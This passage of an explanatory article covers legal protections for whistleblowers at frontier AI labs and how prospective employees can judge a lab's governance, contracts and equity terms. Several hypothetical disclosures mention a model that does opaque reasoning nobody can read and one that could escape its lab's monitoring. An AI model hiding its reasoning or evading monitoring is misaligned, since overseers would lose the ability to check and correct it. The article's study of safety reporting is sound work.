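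None of the five companies appears to publish how many safety reports it receives or what it does about them. The first official figures should come from California's attorney general, who must publish an anonymised summary every year starting in 2027. The summary will cover only reports that reach that office.

The lifetime ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's British contracts allows a rough comparison between an internal complaint and publicity. Andreas Kirsch says his formal disclosure in September 2026 changed nothing, but Google began to back down nine days after he and Sofia Liguori made the clause public. Google says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, according to IBTimes UK. Anyone watching would conclude that publicity works faster, although the company may already have been considering Kirsch's complaint.

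### Four disclosures

| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill as introduced | Best alternative today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk assessor writes to California's attorney general | Protects her | Probably protects her | Section 1102.5, if she suspects a violation |
| A pretraining researcher posts publicly | No protection | No protection | British or EU law, on strict conditions |
| A contractor tells a member of Congress | Probably no protection | Protects him | New York's law, if he works there |
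| A researcher gives model details to an outside evaluator | No protection | No protection | The company's permission |

Suppose the risk assessor works at OpenAI in San Francisco and learns that the company is about to release a model without a safeguard its framework requires. She can send her test results to California's attorney general, and OpenAI cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to stop her. The attorney general may pass the report to lawmakers, the governor or federal officials, but must first weigh the risk to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. If she used New York's portal, SB 53 would not protect her, because New York's attorney general is neither California's attorney general nor a federal authority.

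Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect a pretraining researcher who posts on X that his employer is racing towards disaster, because neither covers public posts. SB 53 also doesn't cover his job. Jacob Coxon avoided this problem by leaving Anthropic before he posted. If he had posted while employed there, Anthropic could probably have dismissed him lawfully, even though it tolerated Evan Hubinger's posts.

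*Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) argues that legal protection should depend on the warning, not on the channel used to report it. This has some merit, since a warning is equally true whether an employee posts it on X or sends it to an official. But officials can keep a method of attack secret, while one posted online can't be taken back. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other reporting had failed or was futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. This seems about right, provided the employee needs only a reasonable belief that one of these conditions applies.

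A contractor who tests models for a lab might tell a congresswoman that managers deleted his worst results. Grassley's federal bill is meant to protect people like him, but it isn't law. If he worked in Manhattan, he could rely on New York's statute, which includes Congress in its list of public bodies. He would need to have reasonably believed there was a specific danger and tried to tell the lab first. The same contractor would have much less protection in San Francisco. Even the federal bill would not cover a tester who worked for an evaluation organisation that the lab did not pay.

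The last researcher tells an evaluator that a new model does much of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, a fact the lab had left out of its briefing. California law doesn't protect this disclosure, even if she is right about the danger and the evaluator is the person best able to understand it. A federal trade secrets law gives immunity from lawsuits to people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, but it doesn't cover telling an evaluator, and it doesn't protect anyone from being fired.

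British law is more flexible, and a court could treat an evaluator with secure systems as a more reasonable recipient of a disclosure than a newspaper. Anthropic's agreement with METR would not help a whistleblower who disclosed model architecture, because the agreement excludes it.

### What the dismissed OpenAI researchers could claim

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of sharing information with "a third-party AI safety organization". They could not claim SB 53 protection for those exchanges, whatever they contained. They could argue that OpenAI had authorised the exchanges, but that argument concerns company rules, and an at-will employer may dismiss someone over a misunderstanding. SB 53 would not protect them for signing a petition either.

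They would have a better claim if OpenAI dismissed them partly for what they told people inside the company. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on opaque models with a board member and a senior executive. To use SB 53, he would have to show that assessing or managing critical risks was part of his job, that at least one of them had authority over him or was a covered employee able to act on what he said, and that he described a specific danger at OpenAI. A warning that a particular model could escape OpenAI's monitoring would probably be specific enough, but a general proposal for the whole industry might not be.

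Korbak was worried that METR would get too little access. He may have made a protected disclosure if he told managers that this would leave a specific danger undetected or breach OpenAI's published framework, but probably not if he only asked for more access. Wang's report that she had opened an executive's email by mistake was not a disclosure about catastrophic risk, so she would need to identify a separate warning of her own.

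Their job descriptions would not matter under Grassley's bill, but OpenAI could argue that it had responded appropriately to the danger by inviting METR to investigate. SB 53 does not allow that defence. If any of the three showed that a protected disclosure had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

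## How a prospective employee can assess a lab

An employee who sues over a dismissal may wait years for a judgment. A candidate can learn much of what would matter in that lawsuit before she joins by reading the lab's public documents, questioning current and former staff, and then reading the contract. She can use the documents to prepare her questions, and the answers to decide which contract terms to negotiate. She has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it.

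### Public documents

A company's charter, or its prospectus if its shares are listed, sets out who can dismiss the chief executive and who can replace the people with that power. A prospective employee should also check whether the seats that carry this power are currently filled, since Anthropic's trust has had trouble filling its own.

A prospective employee can check whether a lab's safety framework names who makes the final decision on a release. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that xAI's names no decision-maker.

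A prospective employee can also compare the lab's safety framework with earlier versions, which web archives usually keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An employee of such a lab can't know in advance whether a failed test would lead to a pause.

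The reporting policy matters because most people complain internally first. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers the agency rewarded had first reported internally. The candidate should check whether the policy covers breaches of the safety framework, who reads reports, and who reads a report if it accuses that person.

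To judge a lab's record, a prospective employee can list its dated, measurable promises and check whether it kept them. Examples include OpenAI's promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to superalignment and Anthropic's promise that its trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. A promise to "take safety seriously" isn't useful here because nobody could show that the company had broken it. Promises that were expensive to keep are the best evidence. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends looking at large expenditures and corporate deals instead of statements.

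A prospective employee can also examine a lab's lobbying. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's draft federal bill would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. The order would have expired after 45 days. Anthropic has promised to revise other parts of the draft. Someone who wants to join Anthropic because it supports regulation should ask her interviewers what they think of these limits on halting training.

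### How the scorecards grade governance

The latest edition of the AI Safety Index appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

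One of the six areas, governance and accountability, has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, how good that policy is, and how it has treated people who raised concerns.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Publishes a whistleblowing policy | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | Yes | Yes |
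| OpenAI | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | No | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | No |

Governance makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so a candidate who cares about her freedom to object should look at the governance grade separately. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that its system works. Meta had a reasonable policy but lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

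Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the grades rest largely on public material, supplemented by a survey. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions concern whistleblowing. For Google DeepMind and Meta, which have not published a full policy, the reviewers relied on general codes of conduct and the companies' answers. Meta, for example, said it was developing a channel for reporting catastrophic risks to its chief AI officer. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers, so a candidate can ask an interviewer whether that channel now exists. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it.

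The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information. Some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The absence of reports is weak reassurance about DeepSeek and Z.ai, because China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. Companies also lose marks for not answering the survey, which is one of ten indicators in the area of information sharing, so an F can reflect either bad practices or a lack of disclosure. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the institute's president said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times", and Mistral said the framework did not suit the way it develops models.

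Some of the evidence was also out of date. The description of Anthropic's trust came from the 2025 edition and listed five members, but Ewan Kingston could find only three in mid-2026. OpenAI's grade was set before the company dismissed the three safety researchers in October.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than it seems. 80,000 Hours recommends a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, but its author last updated it in September 2025. None of these scorecards assesses the individual manager a candidate would work for.

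### Questions for interviewers

A prospective employee can ask the hardest questions after the lab has made an offer, when most employers will gladly arrange more conversations. The answers below are invented.

| Question | A useful answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release that the chief executive wants? | "Nobody. The safety team advises, and he decides." | "Safety is everyone's job here." |
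| When did someone last stop or delay one? | "In spring. A model failed a biology test and we held it for three weeks." | "We would never release an unsafe model." |
| Who sets the safety lead's pay? | "The head of research, and launch dates affect the bonus." | "We pay everyone competitively." |
| Has anyone declined a project, and what happened to them? | "Two people on my team. One moved to other work and the other left within a year." | "People can always raise concerns." |

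Three of the useful answers are at least partly unfavourable to the lab. They are useful because the candidate can check them with another person. She should ask her future manager and a junior colleague the same questions separately. If the manager remembers a three-week delay and the colleague has never heard of one, the delay may have been minor, or the lab may not tell its staff about such decisions.

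An interviewer may have to keep the details of a model secret, but can usually say whether its release was delayed and who ordered the delay. Some will refuse to say even that, as Zico Kolter did about OpenAI's safety committee. If so, the power to delay a release may still have been used, but the candidate should not count it as a confirmed safeguard.

A prospective employee should ask whether the safety lead loses pay by delaying a launch, who can move the safety team to another department, and whether her own job could change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs reducing catastrophic risk to try for other roles. It also says that current employees are mostly honest, but warns that companies tend to select people who believe in their decisions.

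### How to interpret what former staff say

A candidate should talk to several people who left at different times, including at least one who left on good terms. She should first ask whether they are free to criticise the company. Someone bound by a secret non-disparagement agreement may not be allowed to answer, so she should treat "I can't discuss that" as missing information, not as a hint of scandal.

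Other people who have left the lab can help a prospective employee interpret a former employee's silence. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited former employees who were free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. If four people left a team in the same month and three say they signed no non-disparagement agreement, the fourth probably didn't either, unless they negotiated separate terms. But people also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to exit agreements.

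When a prospective employee talks to an unhappy former employee, she should separate the events described from the explanations given for them. Another former colleague may be able to confirm "They cancelled the test two days before launch," but "They never cared about safety" is a conclusion that someone who lost a promotion or an argument may reach too easily. Asking the former employee how the company would respond often brings out facts missing from the first account.

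Satisfied former employees can be biased too. One who still holds $3 million in shares has a financial reason to praise the lab and help it recruit. The candidate can politely ask about any such stake, and most people will at least say whether they still own equity.

### The contract

Before signing, a candidate should ask for the equity plan, her grant agreement and the lab's standard exit agreement, which OpenAI's staff used to see only when they were leaving. If the lab will not show her the exit agreement, she can ask it to promise in the offer letter that her vested equity will not depend on signing anything later. A lab that does not plan to use equity to pressure departing staff gives up very little by agreeing.

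A prospective employee should search the equity documents for "cancel", "forfeit", "repurchase" and "sole discretion". Some plans let a company take back vested equity, or buy it at a low price, after dismissing someone for "cause". If the definition of cause includes any breach of confidentiality policy, she could lose her vested equity over a disputed accusation.

The form of the equity also matters. An employee who leaves with stock options may have only about three months to buy the shares before losing the right to do so. Some private companies grant stock units that become shares only when the company goes public or is acquired, however long the employee has worked there.

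A prospective employee should ask whether former staff can take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff, and get the answer in writing. She should also ask whether she could donate her equity. One former OpenAI employee wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company did not let them donate theirs. Such a restriction could become a problem if she later applies to a government body or an independent evaluator, which may not want her to own part of a company she assesses.

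A prospective employee needs to know how long a non-compete clause lasts, whether the lab pays her during that time, which country's law applies, and whether the clause covers nonprofits as well as commercial rivals.

Publication rules should name the person who approves outside writing and set a deadline for the decision. Without a deadline, a manager can block an article by never answering. A prospective employee should also ask whether the rules cover essays and talks that use only public information.

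A prospective employee can check whether the lab may inspect her personal devices, as OpenAI asked to do in its leak investigation, or install software on them. The simplest protection is to ask for a work phone and keep all work off her own.

### One offer and three leaving dates

Suppose a private American lab offers a safety researcher a job in London. Converted into dollars, the salary is $300,000 a year, with a signing bonus of $60,000 that she must repay if she leaves within a year. The equity is worth $2.4 million and vests over four years. None of it vests until she has worked for 12 months, when the first quarter vests at once. After that, $50,000 vests every month.

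A prospective employee asks a lab for its documents and finds four problems. The lab sends the equity plan but not the exit agreement. The plan lets the lab decide which former employees may take part in a tender offer. The contract includes an unpaid six-month non-compete. She would also need approval to publish anything about AI, and the lab has no deadline to respond.

The figures in the table are before tax. They apply if the share price stays the same, no tender offer takes place before she leaves, and she earns nothing during the six months.

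| She leaves after | Unvested equity lost | Bonus repaid | Salary lost to the non-compete | Total lost | Vested equity she may be unable to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $2.4 million | $60,000 | $150,000 | $2.61 million | None |
| 18 months | $1.5 million | None | $150,000 | $1.65 million | $0.9 million |
| 36 months | $0.6 million | None | $150,000 | $0.75 million | $1.8 million |

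Most of the unvested equity is pay for work she would no longer do, and another employer might replace some of it. But if she left after 11 months, she would lose the first $600,000 after doing eleven-twelfths of the work for it. If she discovers a serious problem then, she has a strong reason to say nothing for four more weeks.

Leaving becomes much cheaper with time only if the lab lets her take part in tender offers. If it shuts her out, the last two columns add up to $2.55 million after both 18 and 36 months, because the equity that vests in between moves from money she would certainly lose to money she can reach only with the lab's permission.

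Better exit terms could be worth more to her than a higher salary. A raise of $50,000 would bring her $150,000 over three years. A written right to sell on the same terms as current staff would protect $1.8 million by then, and pay during the non-compete would save her another $150,000. If her equity vested monthly from the start, she would keep $550,000 if she left after 11 months. OpenAI and xAI dropped their waiting periods for vesting in 2025, so monthly vesting from the start is a reasonable request.

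The lab may refuse to change a plan that covers all its staff. She could then ask to work in San Francisco, where the non-compete would be void, or value the equity at well below $2.4 million when comparing offers.

### The arguments for and against joining

The 80,000 Hours guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, summarizes its recommendation as "it's complicated". It considers some jobs at frontier labs, including alignment research, work on safety policies, and protecting models from theft, among the best available for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. People in these jobs have stronger models, more computing power and more knowledgeable colleagues than they would elsewhere, and they may do good even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous.

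Most jobs at a lab mainly help it succeed and build more powerful models faster. The guide includes marketing, fundraising, human resources and engineering work on larger models in this group. It advises against taking such jobs unless the candidate is very confident in the lab's leadership and structure.

80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A lab that hires a candidate presumably expects her to do the job better than the next applicant, and high salaries suggest that good staff are scarce. If she believes the work is harmful, she also has an ordinary moral reason not to do it herself.

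The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against working at any of the leading labs. It claims that no lab has a workable method for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. If she discovers something important, a confidentiality agreement may stop her from taking it elsewhere.

The claim about one more researcher is weaker than it looks. If one person hardly improves safety, one person may hardly speed up development either, in which case the choice matters less both ways. The point about confidentiality is stronger, and the candidate can test it by asking how much of the safety team's work the lab has published in the past year.

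The guide also values what people learn at a lab and can use later, which assumes they have plenty of time. The revised guide suggested that AI might transform society within the next few decades. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI staff, now warns that employees' influence "may disappear soon". If so, a junior engineer who plans to spend five years gaining experience before moving to safety work may be too late.

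80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest. A co-founder of its largest funder is married to Daniela Amodei, who is president of Anthropic and owns equity in the company. The guide still sets out the case against working at such companies in detail.

The case for joining is strongest when the job aims directly at reducing risk, the manager answers questions plainly, and the candidate could live with the exit terms. Hoping to improve a lab's culture from an ordinary product job is a much weaker reason. 80,000 Hours says such influence should be a bonus, not the main purpose. It lists government institutes, universities and nonprofits such as METR as alternatives, although they usually pay less.

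### Staying able to leave

An employee with savings can resign without first finding another job. Suppose the researcher in London spends $8,000 a month and wants enough to live for nine months without pay, which covers the non-compete and a short job search. She needs $72,000, plus perhaps $18,000 for a lawyer. If she saves $6,000 a month, she will have the $90,000 after 15 months. During her first year, she should also set aside enough to repay the signing bonus, and check whether she would have to repay the amount before tax or only what she received.

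A foreign employee also has to plan for her visa. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

80,000 Hours advises people at labs to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Such friends are more likely to notice if an employee starts excusing things she would once have objected to. 80,000 Hours also recommends spending time with safety researchers elsewhere, though she should first ask the lab what she may discuss with them and keep the answer in writing.

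A prospective employee should have an employment lawyer who doesn't also work for the lab read the contract before she signs it. The lawyer can tell her which clauses a court would probably enforce and which protected disclosures she could make in her job. If she later needs advice about a concern, she should call from her own phone, because the lab may be able to read anything on a work device.
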